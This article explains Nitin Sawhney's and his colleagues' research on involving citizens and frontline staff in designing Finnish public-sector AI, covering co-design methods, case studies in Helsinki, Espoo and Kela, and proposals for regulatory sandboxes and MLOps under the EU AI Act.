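# Nitin Sawhney on involving citizens in the design of public-sector AI

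## Why Sawhney opposes leaving public-sector AI to technical experts

Nitin Sawhney is a human-computer interaction researcher who studies how governments build and oversee AI services. He argues that citizens, frontline workers and civil servants should shape these services from the start. He opposes technocratic deployment, in which an agency introduces a system on the judgement of technical and administrative experts and gives little say to the people the system affects. Sawhney wrote his doctoral dissertation at the MIT Media Lab, where he worked on audio interfaces and wearable computing, and later taught media studies at The New School in New York. From 2020 to 2025 he was Professor of Practice in computer science at Aalto University, near Helsinki, where he founded the CRAI-CIS (Critical AI and Crisis Interrogatives) research group. He is now a docent and visiting researcher at the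 University of the Arts Helsinki, according to the university's staff profile, *Nitin Sawhney*.

Much of Sawhney's work on government services comes from Civic Agency in AI (CAAI), an Aalto University project that he led from its start in January 2022. Its researchers set out to learn how people talk about public algorithms, how well citizens understand them, and how agencies could change their design process to include citizens. The Kone Foundation, a Finnish funder of research and the arts, gave €326,500 for four years, according to Kone Foundation's *Citizen Agency in AI?*. That funding ended in December 2025. A grant from the Research Council of Finland runs until 31 August 2027. Research.fi's *Civic Agency in AI?*, an entry in the national research database, shows €500,000 beside Sawhney's name and again beside that of Petri Vuorimaa, an Aalto professor, which is probably one sum that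 passed from Sawhney to Vuorimaa. Vuorimaa is now in charge, and Aalto University's *Civic Agency in AI* lists Kaisla Kajava and Antti Rannisto as the team.

### Public-sector AI, participatory design and civic agency

Public-sector AI is software that uses machine learning or automated inference to deliver or support a government service. Most Finnish examples are modest. Libraries use it to recommend books, a chatbot advises expectant mothers, and Kela, the national social insurance institution, has chatbots for its customers. *Engaging civil society in designing public sector AI* (Drobotowicz, Sekar and Truong, 2023) cites a European survey with 686 such services, 34 of them in Finland, and identifies nine in the City of Helsinki's public register. A later European Commission collection has nearly 1,500 services. According to the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic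 use of AI in government*, 58% of those were still in planning, piloting or development, so most of the designs could presumably still be changed.

Participatory design is a tradition, begun in Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s, in which the people a system affects help design it. Co-design is the joint work itself, in which designers and affected people define the problem and develop solutions together. For a benefits chatbot, claimants and caseworkers would help decide which questions it should answer and when it should transfer someone to a human, before anyone builds it.

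Civic agency is people's capacity to understand, influence and challenge the public services that affect them. A claimant has some civic agency if she can find out that software sorted her application and knows how to object. She has more if people like her had a say in whether and how the agency uses software to sort applications. Both depend on algorithmic literacy, which means understanding how algorithms work, and where agencies use them, well enough to question them.

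### The argument

Sawhney makes his case across interviews, talks and joint papers, and some of the arguments come from his colleagues. The case starts with the inferences that agencies draw about people by running software on their records. In Aalto University's *Participatory research to improve artificial intelligence based public sector services*, an article from early 2022, Sawhney warned of systems whose inferences "may not be fair or accurate". His hypothetical example was a library's borrowing history. Someone who borrows books on terrorism for research could look like a terrorist to an untrustworthy actor who reads the record. The example doesn't quite suit his purpose, because the danger comes from who gets hold of the data, and a strict rule on data sharing would deal with that without involving citizens. In a talk summarised in IISc's *Civic Agency in AI* (2023), Sawhney named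 more serious uses: biometric surveillance and criminal justice, where people risk unfair incrimination if civil society cannot challenge what the state is doing.

Sawhney's colleague Bruna de Castro e Silva of Tampere University said in the Aalto article that algorithmic decision-making often does disproportionate harm to the most disadvantaged. She cited research in general rather than a particular case, but a Dutch case fits her claim closely. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for benefit fraud and falsely accused tens of thousands of families. According to Civil Service College Singapore's *AI in Government*, the accusations fell disproportionately on ethnic minorities and families with dual nationality, sometimes over only a missing signature. Officials suspended the families' benefits and often made them repay thousands of euros.

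The argument from these harms to participation assumes that people who live or work with a service know things about it that its developers do not. This premise has to be pieced together from several sources. Kajava and Sawhney come close to it in a 2023 book chapter, which takes up the feminist scholar Alison Adam's question of whose knowledge AI systems represent and points to the tacit, local knowledge of "diverse publics". In the Kone Foundation's *AI is now entering our lives via public services* (2023), the CAAI team said that development teams often lack diversity of ethnicity, gender and experience, and that this can make services less inclusive and less innovative. The most concrete support comes from the project's final summary for the Kone Foundation. Welfare caseworkers told the researchers that fitting the law to a complicated case was what made their work meaningful, and that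 no algorithm should compromise it. They did want help with translation and with navigating scattered documents. A developer who had not asked them might easily have automated the legal judgement instead. However, this is evidence about what staff know, and the argument also needs the premise to hold for citizens.

Wrong inferences and unequal harm are good reasons to put some check on developers, but auditors, courts or better experts could provide that check. The case for involving affected people in design depends on their knowing something auditors don't, or on their having a right to a say regardless of what they know. In *Opening the echo chamber*, an article from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence about his group's seminars, Sawhney said of AI development in general that inclusion and power structures have to be considered "from the very beginning". In the same article,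 his colleague Ana Paula Gonzalez Torres warned computer scientists that inside a "technical echo chamber" they would not see how their own work might do harm.

In the Aalto University article, Sawhney observed that well-funded American startups were already selling tools to help companies cope with AI regulation, and argued that transparency and accountability work should not be left to commercial actors alone. He did not explain why in detail. The likeliest reason is that such a firm works for the developer who pays it and has no duty to the citizens its client's system affects. He also said that if Finland could devise participatory ways to make systems explainable and accountable, it would have a "competitive edge against the rest of the world". He made this forecast before the EU had adopted its AI Act, and offered no figures to support it. It reads best as an appeal to officials and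 companies who might otherwise see participation purely as a cost.

### What practitioners told the researchers in 2023

Sawhney would have little to object to if experts already consulted the public routinely, so his group interviewed some of them to find out whether they did. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on Inclusion and Civic Empowerment in Finnish Public Sector AI* (2023) reports in-depth interviews with ten practitioners who managed, developed or designed AI services at three large Finnish public organisations, in municipal services, taxation and social insurance. Karolina Drobotowicz, a doctoral researcher on the project, was first author, and Nghiep Lucy Truong, Johanna Ylipulli, Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney were co-authors. The researchers wanted to know about the practitioners’ attitudes to inclusive AI services, their working practices and the difficulties they met.

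The practitioners used "inclusion" to mean accessible public services for all members of society. This aim concerns the finished service, so an agency could meet it in full, with plain language and several translations, without involving any member of the public in the design.

Civic empowerment had three meanings for them:

- institutional transparency, so that people know what the organisation is doing
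- civic participation in shaping the services
- making the services easier to use

Only participation gives citizens a say in the decisions. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, draw on the study to distinguish "functional empowerment", in which governments build AI that helps citizens with daily tasks, from "democratic empowerment", in which citizens take part in designing it. A chatbot that answers at midnight empowers its users in the functional sense but gives them no more influence than they had before. According to Drobotowicz and colleagues, discussion of inclusion and empowerment in the Finnish public sector was only just beginning.

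The researchers also inferred two cultures from what they heard. Expert culture is practitioners' tendency to value their own expertise over the knowledge of people affected by a service. Risk-averse culture is public bodies' tendency to withhold information about planned services for fear of losing reputation or trust. The two could easily reinforce each other. Officials who keep quiet about a service until launch prevent outsiders from changing it beforehand, and if they think outsiders have little to add, they will not notice what they missed.

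Some evidence beyond the interviews supports this, though it comes from the same group. Drobotowicz, Sekar and Truong report that in a project on AI for Helsinki schools, the main ideas came solely from technical experts, and the people likely to be affected joined only at a late prototype stage. The CAAI team also told the Kone Foundation about hesitation to engage citizens and fears about reputation that reduce transparency.

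The ten interviews show that these ideas exist among people who run Finnish services, and that practitioners mean quite different things by "empowerment". They are far too few to show how common either culture is, or whether tax officials differ from municipal ones. They also don't establish that the cultures cause citizens' exclusion, since a shortage of money or time would produce much the same pattern. The paper claims only that the cultures "may influence (or hinder)" empowerment, but Murray-Rust and colleagues, citing it two years later, describe them as barriers without that qualification.

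The study also included no citizens, so it cannot show whether Finns want to help design a tax service or would be satisfied with one that worked and had staff to answer the phone. In autumn 2025, nearly 6,500 people took part in a later, much larger online discussion of AI in public services, run by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra and the software company Reaktor. The main result, reported in Sitra's *Finns expect the use of AI in public services to be transparent*, was that participants wanted such AI to be transparent and European and to leave humans in control. Participants could propose their own statements, but the organisers did not define AI in detail, and Sitra's *Key findings from the analysis of the Voxit discussion* cautions that some people were probably thinking of chatbots and others of whole IT systems. The participants' desire for human control also does not show that they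 want to help design these systems.

### Who acts in the language of AI policy

Kajava, who led the project's linguistic analysis, and Sawhney studied a less obvious way experts' decisions can escape challenge, through the wording of policy documents. For *Language of Algorithms* (2023), they collected all 20 reports, nearly 1,300 pages, that AI Watch, the European Commission's knowledge service on AI, published in 2020 and 2021. They used grammar-parsing software to find sentences with "AI" as the subject of an active verb. The verbs included "provides", "improves", "helps", "creates", "supports", "achieves", "protects" and "threatens".

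Kajava and Sawhney cite a statement that AI "has contributed to countering the current COVID-19 pandemic" as an example of personification with metonymy. Metonymy is the use of one thing's name for something connected with it, as when "the palace" stands for the king. Here "AI" stands for the people who developed, funded and used certain software, and the statement describes it as if it were a person who acts. This wording leaves out the people involved, and so also leaves out the question of who chose to do this and whether they chose well.

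Metaphors can also hide the people who make decisions about AI. The reports often describe AI as a force and its adoption as a race. Describing AI as a force that brings about "labour market transformations" suggests that governments can only prepare for it, and obscures the decisions of employers and ministries. Calling adoption a race focuses attention on how fast Europe is moving, so the questions of whether a given agency should adopt a given system, and who should be asked, hardly come up. Kajava and Sawhney borrow the term "sociotechnical blindness" for this failure to see the people in the system, and want attention back on the human decisions in design, operation and governance.

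Between April and August 2021, the European Commission took feedback on its proposed AI Act. Kajava and Sawhney used keyword software to analyse roughly 300 English-language responses. Companies and business associations were the most prominent respondents, ahead of non-governmental organisations and academic institutions. Companies wrote about the definition of AI and the burden of compliance, while academic institutions raised harm to individuals and social groups, human rights and democratic values. Kajava and Sawhney remark that large, established organisations often have access to this sort of engagement that civil society does not.

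The grammatical finding is sound but limited, because the authors list the verbs without counting how often ministries or companies appear as their subjects. They also did not test how readers interpret such sentences. "AI improves healthcare" may be harmless shorthand to an official who knows which hospital bought what. The keyword analysis, which they call preliminary, shows who sent in responses and what they wrote about, but not whom the Commission listened to. Gonzalez Torres, Kajava and Sawhney went on to discuss the implications for governance in *Emerging AI Discourses and Policies in the EU*, a 2023 conference paper in CRAI-CIS's *Publications*. Kajava has since studied how talk of risk in EU policy is changing in *Post-GPT Policy*, written with different co-authors, including Öhman.

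### The case for leaving it to experts

The best argument for leaving public-sector AI to technical experts is probably speed. A benefits agency has to decide a great many cases, and claimants wait for their money until it does. If specialists can have a sound system running by spring, spending a year on workshops would also harm the disadvantaged people whom de Castro e Silva worries about. The Finnish Ministry of Finance, quoted in Implement Consulting Group's *The AI opportunity for eGovernment in Finland* (2025), expects generative AI at its best to open new ways to make public work more efficient. People in Finland who want faster automation often point to Estonia and its enabling legislation. Riikka Koulu of the University of Helsinki replies, in India Education Diary's *Empowering Citizens*, that Estonia could move quickly largely because it rewrote its laws at independence. Koulu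 hopes that Finland's much older constitutional tradition will help to challenge the idea that everything must be digital.

Sawhney's colleagues Drobotowicz, Sekar and Truong concede that participatory research often takes extensive resources over several months or longer, and that their own proposals do not address the lack of resources and capacity. The expense is hard to justify for a book recommender, but the Dutch case suggests that spending too little on the design of software that helps to decide who gets a benefit can cause harm.

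One argument for leaving public-sector AI to experts is that a layperson cannot judge error rates, data security or administrative law after an afternoon's introduction. Kajava and Sawhney partly agree. They warn that citizens without an informed understanding may refuse to take part, or may take part unquestioningly, and they propose spreading algorithmic literacy. But expert judgement has a mixed record too. Researchers spent nearly a year and a half observing the development of a generative AI tool meant to help Finnish claims specialists navigate guidance documents. The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration even when AI tools fail* reports that such projects can continue, and tie up resources, even when the tools underperform. This weakens the claim that experts left to themselves will drop what does not work, though it does not show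 that citizens would have stopped the project sooner.

The civil servants who commission software answer to ministers and city councillors, who answer to voters. Twelve volunteers in a workshop answer to nobody, so it is also fair to ask why their preferences should count for more than those of the voters who stayed at home. The risk-averse culture described in the interview study suggests a partial reply. Voters cannot hold a council to account for a planned service that officials have kept quiet about, so experts may already be unaccountable to voters while a service is being planned. But an agency could fix that by publishing its plans early, without inviting anyone to help draw them up.

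## How the co-design work is done

In 2023, Drobotowicz, Sekar and Truong, three researchers in Sawhney's group, proposed a method for involving people in planning public services. They thank Sawhney in their position paper but do not list him as an author. They chose techniques for each stage of a service's life, from the first interviews to everyday use. Most of the techniques come from other designers, and the three picked those that in their experience suited public agencies and AI. They do not describe any service that has gone through every stage.

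### The method, stage by stage

The work begins with interviews that the participant leads. Drobotowicz, Sekar and Truong object that an ordinary interview, in which the researcher brings the questions, makes the researcher the expert and the other person an object of study, which reinforces expert culture. They prefer to ask for a story. Someone who claims housing benefit, for example, might describe an application that went wrong, and the interviewer would base follow-up questions on that account. The researchers may then hear about problems they would not have thought to ask about.

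Next, designers and citizens try a few small exercises together, a step known as access design. This lets everyone try out the collaboration before committing months to it. They work out what they want from the project, and anyone who finds it isn't for them can leave early.

The group then uses participatory systems mapping to draw how the parts of a problem affect one another. A claimant might connect a confusing letter to a missing document, and a caseworker might connect the missing document to a three-week delay. The map helps them see where a small change could do a lot of good, and where it could have unintended effects. They also map the people and organisations involved, and return to that map several times to discuss roles and power. Drobotowicz, Sekar and Truong hope that such maps can help turn community members into decision-makers. But a group does not necessarily gain power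 by mapping it accurately, and the three do not explain how an agency would hand over a decision.

In this method, the public helps come up with ideas for services, which designers and researchers usually do on their own. This is probably the most important stage, because someone can still propose a clearer letter instead of a chatbot. Citizens and officials also work out together how the agency will tell the public about the planned service, which would make it hard for a risk-averse agency to keep quiet about it.

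Everyone involved also helps define the indicators for judging the service. An agency might want to count the phone calls a chatbot saves, while claimants might care more about how many people got their money on time. The indicators they agree on determine what data to collect. After launch, designers and participants observe how people use the service over time and evaluate each new version.

### AI for Helsinki's vocational schools

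Drobotowicz had recommended shared indicators two years earlier, in a project on AI for Helsinki's vocational schools. Sawhney is connected to that project through Critical AI and Data Justice in Society, a course he taught at Aalto. His students examined the ethics of AI and did case studies of algorithmic services run by public providers. Aalto University says that the CAAI project grew out of this course and that a policy research clinic extended the case studies in summer 2021.

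Helsinki's Education Division ran the clinic with the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard University and Saidot, a Finnish start-up subcontracted by the city. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *A New Approach to Experiential Learning*, a dozen graduate students in law, computer science, education and other fields met online for three weeks. They worked on AI-HOKS, a tool the city was already developing. It would use learning analytics, the collection and analysis of data about learners, to personalise study programmes, support well-being and keep students from dropping out. The city gave the clinic no student data, even anonymised. Two city officials and Saidot's chief executive guided the graduate students and commented on their work.

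Sawhney's part in the clinic seems to have been indirect. The clinic's project page, Berkman Klein Center's *AI*, lists Urs Gasser and Sandra Cortesi as the team, and Sawhney is not an author of either of the two main reports. His colleague Drobotowicz led the group that wrote one of them, a playbook for the city, and another colleague, Bruna de Castro e Silva, co-wrote the other, on stakeholder engagement.

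For the playbook, the group adapted a method that Coboi Lab had used in Sant Boi de Llobregat, a town near Barcelona. Drobotowicz, Vidal and colleagues (2021), in *The Playbook on participation and accountability in City Challenges*, divide the work into four phases:

- **Observation:** a lead team from the city defines the problem and checks whether a collaboration could work. That takes a sense of urgency, an influential champion and enough resources.
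- **Exploration:** the lead team forms an "impact group" of stakeholders, who bring in their perspectives and agree on a vision.
- **Action plan:** the two groups devise specific actions together.
- **Implementation:** they design and test prototypes, monitor the results and report them to the public.

The group marked each activity as essential, recommended or possible and estimated how long it would take, so that busy officials could choose among them. At the central workshop, participants would discuss what they could learn from each other, what goals they shared, how to make the tool and how to make sure it worked. The group stressed that students should take part, especially those from vulnerable groups.

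The playbook is less participatory at the start than its principles require. Drobotowicz and colleagues write that settling why the tool is a good idea requires involving many stakeholders from the first definition of the problem. Yet they assign the essential step of defining the problem to the core team alone, and allow thirty minutes to two hours for it. Students would join one phase later. This may have been a concession to circumstances, since the group understood that the city was already in the implementation phase and that they could only invite it to revisit earlier phases. One question they suggested to officials was whether the main problem was drop-out or outdated teaching, which is a very basic question to leave open when the tool already had a pilot.

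The other group started from ethical principles and human rights. In *Municipal Stakeholder Engagement Strategies for Learning Analytics and AI in Education*, de Castro e Silva, Ly and colleagues (2021) drew up a matrix that matches those principles to the risks of the school project, the people affected and suitable ways to involve them. They proposed a steering committee and working groups drawn from inside and outside the city administration. They also mocked up web pages for Helsinki's public AI register, where people could comment on the project and learn how to take part. Co-author Franziska Poszler acknowledged to the Berkman Klein Center that participation can slow a project down, but she thought participation mattered more in schools because people who depend on public education cannot avoid the AI in it.

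The clinic produced detailed plans for participation. But Drobotowicz, Sekar and Truong report that in the project itself, technical experts supplied the main ideas and the people affected joined only at the late prototyping stage.

In March 2022 the City of Helsinki invited companies to build an AI tool for its schools in a trial. In its call for bids, *Ethical AI in Learning*, the city capped the price at €59,000 before tax for about a year's work and asked for a proof of concept, an early version that shows whether an idea can work. The Education Division had already defined seven uses for AI in teaching. City experts would develop the tool with the company. Learners and teachers would join "if necessary", and pupils would start testing in October or November, around the time of the mid-term evaluation. Of the 100 points for written bids, 25 were for the company's ethical approach and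 none were specifically for involving learners or teachers.

The City of Helsinki required the company to publish and explain its algorithms, and barred it from using AI to classify or profile learners and from collecting or processing personal data. Such rules protect pupils even if nobody consults them. The city wanted a general tool that would work in many subjects, so this was not simply the next version of AI-HOKS, and the call is weak evidence of what officials learned from the clinic. The city also reserved the right not to start a trial, and there seems to be no public account of a winner or a finished tool.

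### Services for migrants in Espoo

The work in Espoo, Helsinki's neighbour, has come closer to a service in daily use. The city and four universities run Trust-M, a research project on inclusive and trustworthy digital public services for migrants. It began in 2022 and, according to Trust-M's *Creating Trustworthy and Inclusive Digital Public Services for Migrants in Finland*, has funding until autumn 2028. Research.fi's *Designing Inclusive & Trustworthy Digital Public Services for Migrants in Finland* lists Sawhney among the original grant holders. Tom Bäckström, an Aalto professor, now leads the project. Trust-M's *Research-based approach to address public sector challenges* describes the original plan, which was to do participatory design with migrant counselling services in Espoo and Helsinki and then pilot a service with chatbots.

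In *Enhancing Conversations in Migrant Counseling Services*, Truong, Lee and Sawhney (2024) studied how service advisers help migrants in Finland and what AI could add. Migrants relied on the advisers and on other migrants, while advisers often consulted specialists. According to an Aalto master's thesis with the same title, for which Sawhney was an adviser, clients often did not know how municipal services were organised, and the service advisers guided them through complex information spread over several digital services.

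Truong, Lee and Sawhney proposed that AI should summarise the conversation and help adviser and client build a visual account of it. For the thesis, the researcher tested a proof of concept with AI-generated visual summaries that both could reuse later as a memory aid. The aim was to support advisers in live conversations, not replace them. This fits what the participants contributed, because if clients mostly struggle to see which office does what, a picture they can take home may help them more than a faster answer to a single question. The summary also has to be accurate, because a client could follow a mistaken one for weeks.

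In *Design Research Artefacts for Knowledge Co-creation with Civil Servants Supporting Migrants* (2024), other Trust-M researchers (Šerpytytė, Pakpour Haji Agha and colleagues) describe working with Espoo civil servants who meet migrants face to face. The civil servants used mind maps, notebooks and proto-personas (quick sketches of imagined typical clients) to reflect on broad ideas such as integration and trust in society. The researchers chose these tools with the participants' workload in mind, which can determine whether frontline staff take part at all.

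Aalto University's *How trust in digital public services is being built together with migrants* describes workshops in which migrants co-designed communication materials for new residents, including postcards with key information about services. Migrants might prefer postcards because, according to the project's preliminary findings, information about services is plentiful but fragmented. The researchers conclude that more websites would not help, and want something like librarians to organise the information and guide people through it. Zahra Hosseini of the University of Helsinki also found in an interview study that migrants seemed to want chatbots with official backing, although many already used general ones such as ChatGPT.

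According to City of Espoo's *Trust-M*, the researchers would apply what they learned about trust in a pilot AI system that helps migrants find information and deal with public services. By October 2025, City of Espoo's *Trust M -tutkimusprojekti* (2025) listed three outputs:

- a trial of AI translation on the HelloEspoo website, which has information about integration services
- an AI assistant that advisers were piloting, in person and remotely, to find information faster
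- a chatbot for questions about work, housing, childcare and language learning, in the client's own language, by text or speech

The city credits Aalto's research with lessons for building a reliable chatbot. Particular features are harder to trace to what advisers or migrants asked for. The city's description of the assistant mentions quicker searches, better communication and possible machine translation, but not the shared visual summaries that Truong and colleagues proposed. It lists greater trust and lower costs as aims but gives no results for them.

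Varanasi, Šerpytytė and Sawhney (2023), in *Re-evaluating evaluation*, observe that cities usually judge such services by price, technical quality, customer value, customer satisfaction and participation in design. They want services for migrants and other vulnerable groups to be judged on equity, inclusion and trust as well. Their best example is "strong authentication", the secure login that Finnish services require. It applies the same privacy protection to everyone, but during the pandemic it kept many migrants from getting Covid-19 tests and vaccines, and a satisfaction survey shown after login would have missed these migrants.

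Varanasi and colleagues apply the same criticism to participatory design. Joining a workshop takes some privilege, such as free time or reliable transport, and fast development sprints leave little time to build trust with a community. They admit that equity and trust are difficult to measure, and do not say how to do it. The shared indicators in the position paper offer one way to start, since migrants could help decide how to measure whether a service is fair.

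Sawhney also co-authored *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study of conversational AI to help young migrants adapt to a new culture. He and his co-authors warn that cultural bias and a gap between what people expect and what they get could hinder that adaptation.

### Kela's chatbots and claims specialists

When CAAI began, its researchers named Kela's chatbots as a possible case study. They also planned workshops on algorithmic literacy and digital citizenship, which Drobotowicz would lead. Aalto University's privacy notice for the project covers data the researchers collected in collaboration with Kela, so at least some of the work with Kela went ahead.

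*Trust-Affording Action* (2025), by CAAI researcher Antti Rannisto and Fanny Vainionpää of the University of Oulu, is the best account of what Kela's customers think. It uses four rounds of qualitative data to examine how Finns come to trust Kela's algorithmic services and the national Covid-19 tracing app. Rannisto and Vainionpää conclude that trust is often habitual, and that people weigh it consciously when something makes them unsure. One participant wondered how the new technologies could uphold Finns' high trust in their institutions. The worry is reasonable, since surveys cited in the paper found that only 15% of Finns trusted AI services in 2023 and 19% in 2024.

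Customers contributed their experiences and doubts to this research, but there is no sign that they helped to redesign a chatbot. In February 2026, Kela published a register of all its AI applications, including its Finnish-language chatbot, Kela-Kelpo (Kela, 2026). The register lets customers look up how Kela uses AI, but only after Kela has chosen and built the applications.

Staff can also be close to a project without having much influence on it. In the study of a generative AI tool for Finnish claims specialists, the University of Eastern Finland reports that the innovation team asserted its own authority over the tool's development. The researchers counted nine kinds of justification that kept the project going, including efficiency, fairness, employee well-being and the value of bold experiments. When the tool fell short, the team began to say that success depended on organisational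 change and on the users' engagement and AI skills. This gave the specialists some of the responsibility for making the tool work without control over its design. If the specialists and the team had agreed beforehand on how accurate the tool needed to be, the team would have found it harder to change the criteria for success.

### Workshops on vulnerable users and children

Sawhney has also worked with other researchers on how to involve people for whom ordinary workshops are a poor fit. He had earlier run digital storytelling projects with young Palestinians in refugee camps. In 2023 he co-organised a workshop with Houben, van As and colleagues on conversational interfaces, such as chatbots and voice assistants, for vulnerable people. *Participatory Design for Whom?* (Houben, van As and colleagues, 2023), the workshop proposal, gives the examples of people with dementia and of refugees who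 use a chatbot on a government website. An interview that relies on storytelling, for instance, may not suit someone who has trouble remembering what happened. The organisers wanted to produce a working definition of vulnerability and explore how such people could take part in design. Because the paper is a proposal, it has no results.

A workshop on children and AI, "Age Against the Machine", took place in Aarhus, Denmark, on 9 October 2022. University of Oulu's *Workshop on Sunday Oct 9th at NordiCHI 2022 in Aarhus, Denmark* (2022) names Sawhney as one of twelve organisers. The organisers objected that policies on children and AI are child-centred but not child-led, and invited researchers to bring their own children to a conference. The tentative programme had two two-hour sessions and included a 45-minute co-design exercise. In the exercise, children would work with adults they knew,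 for example to imagine an AI friend and what having one would involve. Adults who came without children could join them or work from personas and designs that children had made. The children could choose whether to help present the results.

The University of Oulu later listed the workshop among its past activities, along with a poster on its outcomes. Letting children work with a familiar adult and skip the presentation probably made it easier for them to speak freely. But adults had chosen the subject and the exercises. Children whose parents attend conferences on human-computer interaction also probably know more about AI than most children.

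## Testing AI services with regulators and citizens

An agency also has to show that its services are lawful. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 would put some government services under strict rules. Sawhney and his colleague Gonzalez Torres responded with a proposal for Finnish public bodies in *Devising Regulatory Sandboxes and Responsible Practices* (2022) and *Role of AI Regulatory Sandboxes and MLOps for Finnish Public Sector Services* (2023). They wanted agencies to test high-risk services under a regulator's supervision, with citizens taking part, and to build these services so that the checks could continue after release.

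In the 2023 paper, Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney worry that agencies would otherwise not attempt such services. They wrote it while the Commission, Council and Parliament each had their own version of the Act, so they sometimes had to guess at the final rules. They also say their framework still needs pilots with agencies, companies and regulators.

The Act regulates AI much as EU law regulates lifts or toys. The provider, usually the organisation that develops a system, must show before release that the system meets the requirements. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and make human oversight possible. Systems that assess whether someone is entitled to public benefits are high-risk, but a chatbot that only explains how to fill in a form probably isn't.

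### What happens in a sandbox

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a provider can voluntarily develop and test an AI system with a regulator before full release. The idea comes from financial technology. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Sandboxes*, providers can use a sandbox for a limited time to develop, train, validate and test an innovative system, in real-world conditions where appropriate.

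The regulator and the provider first agree on a plan. The regulator then advises on how to meet the Act's requirements, watches for risks to safety and fundamental rights, and can suspend or end the test if the provider cannot reduce them. A provider that follows the plan in good faith will not be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for harm to other people. In *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, a presentation for Norway's digitalisation agency, Schultz lists this protection among the reasons to take part. Another is permission to use personal data to develop and test certain systems, including ones meant to improve public services.

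That permission could matter a lot to people who claim benefits, because their old case files are probably an agency's most useful test data. Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney do not cover data protection in their paper and refer readers to Norway's sandbox, which specialises in it.

At the end, the regulator reports on what the provider did and what both learned. The provider can use the report as evidence when it has to show that the system complies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* adds that published reports let other organisations learn from the tests. Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney warn against treating a completed test as approval, since a system can still fail or cause harm once it is in wide use.

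### How MLOps extends the checks

MLOps (machine learning operations) is the practice of building, releasing, monitoring and updating machine-learning systems. Its main tool is a pipeline, a series of largely automated steps that takes code and data through testing and into a running service. The pipeline records each version of the model and the data used to build it. After release, it measures the model's performance and sends the results to the developers.

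Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney propose building the legal checks into this routine. Automatic logs would help meet the Act's record-keeping requirement. A model card, a short structured description of a model and its performance, would also record how the team chose its data and handled risks. If software can read the card, the pipeline can use it to produce documents for the regulator and the public. The sandbox plan would define "triggering flags", conditions under which someone has to make a decision before the work continues. Each participant would get a login that shows as much of the pipeline as their role requires.

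A system that was accurate during the test can become inaccurate later, because people ask different questions or the correct answers change. Developers call this drift. Medical regulators have traditionally limited the danger of a changing system by requiring a "locked" algorithm, which stops learning once it is in use. Frequent updates allow quicker repairs, but Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney concede that each one may affect compliance, since the Act regulates the data and requires up-to-date documentation.

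Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney also suggest that MLOps could offer a new kind of redress. Someone harmed by a wrong output could ask for the model itself to be corrected, so that the next person does not suffer the same error. Courts and compensation rarely achieve that so directly. But the researchers do not say who would have to act on such a request or how soon.

### A benefits chatbot, as an illustration

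Suppose an agency wants a chatbot that tells people which documents to send with a housing benefit claim and whether they are likely to qualify. This example and its figures are invented, and Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney do not work through one like it. The chatbot would advise people, and a caseworker would make the decision. The law firm Hannes Snellman wrote in 2025 that Finnish law does not let public bodies use AI for automated decision-making.

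The agency applies to the sandbox and names the requirements it finds hardest to meet, perhaps accuracy and human oversight. It commits staff and money, chooses the citizens who will take part, and writes a contingency plan in case the chatbot harms someone. An ombudsman must also make sure that reports on the test are critical enough. The agency and the regulator agree that at least 90% of sampled answers must match official guidance in every language the chatbot offers.

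Two hundred claimants then give informed consent and use the chatbot for six months. Caseworkers still check every claim, so they can disregard a wrong prediction. The participants meet in a monthly workshop to compare experiences.

In January the government lowers the maximum rent the benefit covers. The share of correct answers falls from 95% to 80%, which triggers a flag. Going back to an earlier version would not help, because every version was trained on the old limit. The team switches off the eligibility answers, corrects and retests the model, and uses the logs to find the people the model misinformed. After release, the agency continues the same measurements without the sandbox's close supervision.

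The monitoring would miss some failures. If the official guidance is confusing, the chatbot could score 95% while claimants keep sending the wrong documents. Claimants and caseworkers would probably notice this first, so it matters what they can do about it.

### What citizens and frontline staff can decide

Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney sort the participants into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Role |
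|---|---|---|
| Core stakeholders | The regulator and the agency | Decide how the sandbox works and agree on the plan and measurements |
| Active participants | Citizens, civil society, other authorities, technology suppliers | Contribute services and feedback, and can influence the core stakeholders |
| Occasional participants | The European Commission, the EU's AI board | Offer expertise, legal interpretation or funding |
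| Surrounding environment | Residents, businesses, standards bodies | Observe and receive information, and may become active participants |

At the start, citizens can help work out what the service should be. During the test, they use it while the developers monitor their interactions. Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney also want citizens to have feedback channels and help validate new services, because citizens can compare the provider's figures with their own experience. They say participants can agree on the measurements together, which resembles the shared indicators in the co-design method. However, they give the core stakeholders, who do not include citizens, the power to settle the plan.

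Frontline staff get even less attention. Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney give data protection officers, data scientists, designers and developers as examples of the staff an agency should commit. Their list doesn't include caseworkers, even though they would have to correct a chatbot's bad advice.

Citizens participate less fully in testing than in the co-design work, where they can still choose a clearer letter over a chatbot. Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney suggest adapting the entry criteria of Norway's sandbox, the first of which is that a project involves AI. A group that chose the letter would have no eligible project. So citizens would have to do their most important work before the agency applies, but the framework does not require the agency to involve them by then.

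The legal basis for involving citizens is also weaker than Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney suggest. They cite the Parliament's draft to support including people whom a system affects indirectly. But the passage they quote lists standards organisations, companies, laboratories, innovation hubs and individual researchers, not citizens or service users.

Other Finnish work on sandboxes is similarly vague about the public's role. Heikkilä et al., in *From Simple Sandbox Process to Regulatory Sandbox Framework*, divide the process into stages and plan to co-design it with experts, regulators, companies and "vested parties". Jokinen, Lagstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Developing Regulatory Sandboxes*, call sandboxes "co-creation platforms for responsible AI innovation" and want to involve civil society alongside industry and academia. An organisation that represents claimants could fit either description,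 but it would not be guaranteed a vote.

### Capture, cost and compliance

A regulator that has spent months helping an agency improve a chatbot may find it hard to oppose its launch. This is a mild form of regulatory capture, in which a supervisor comes to share the interests of the body it supervises. Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney do not discuss capture directly, but the ombudsman, the published results and the power to stop a test would make it less likely. If the agency appointed the ombudsman, as Gonzalez Torres and Sawhney seem to intend, that safeguard would be weak.

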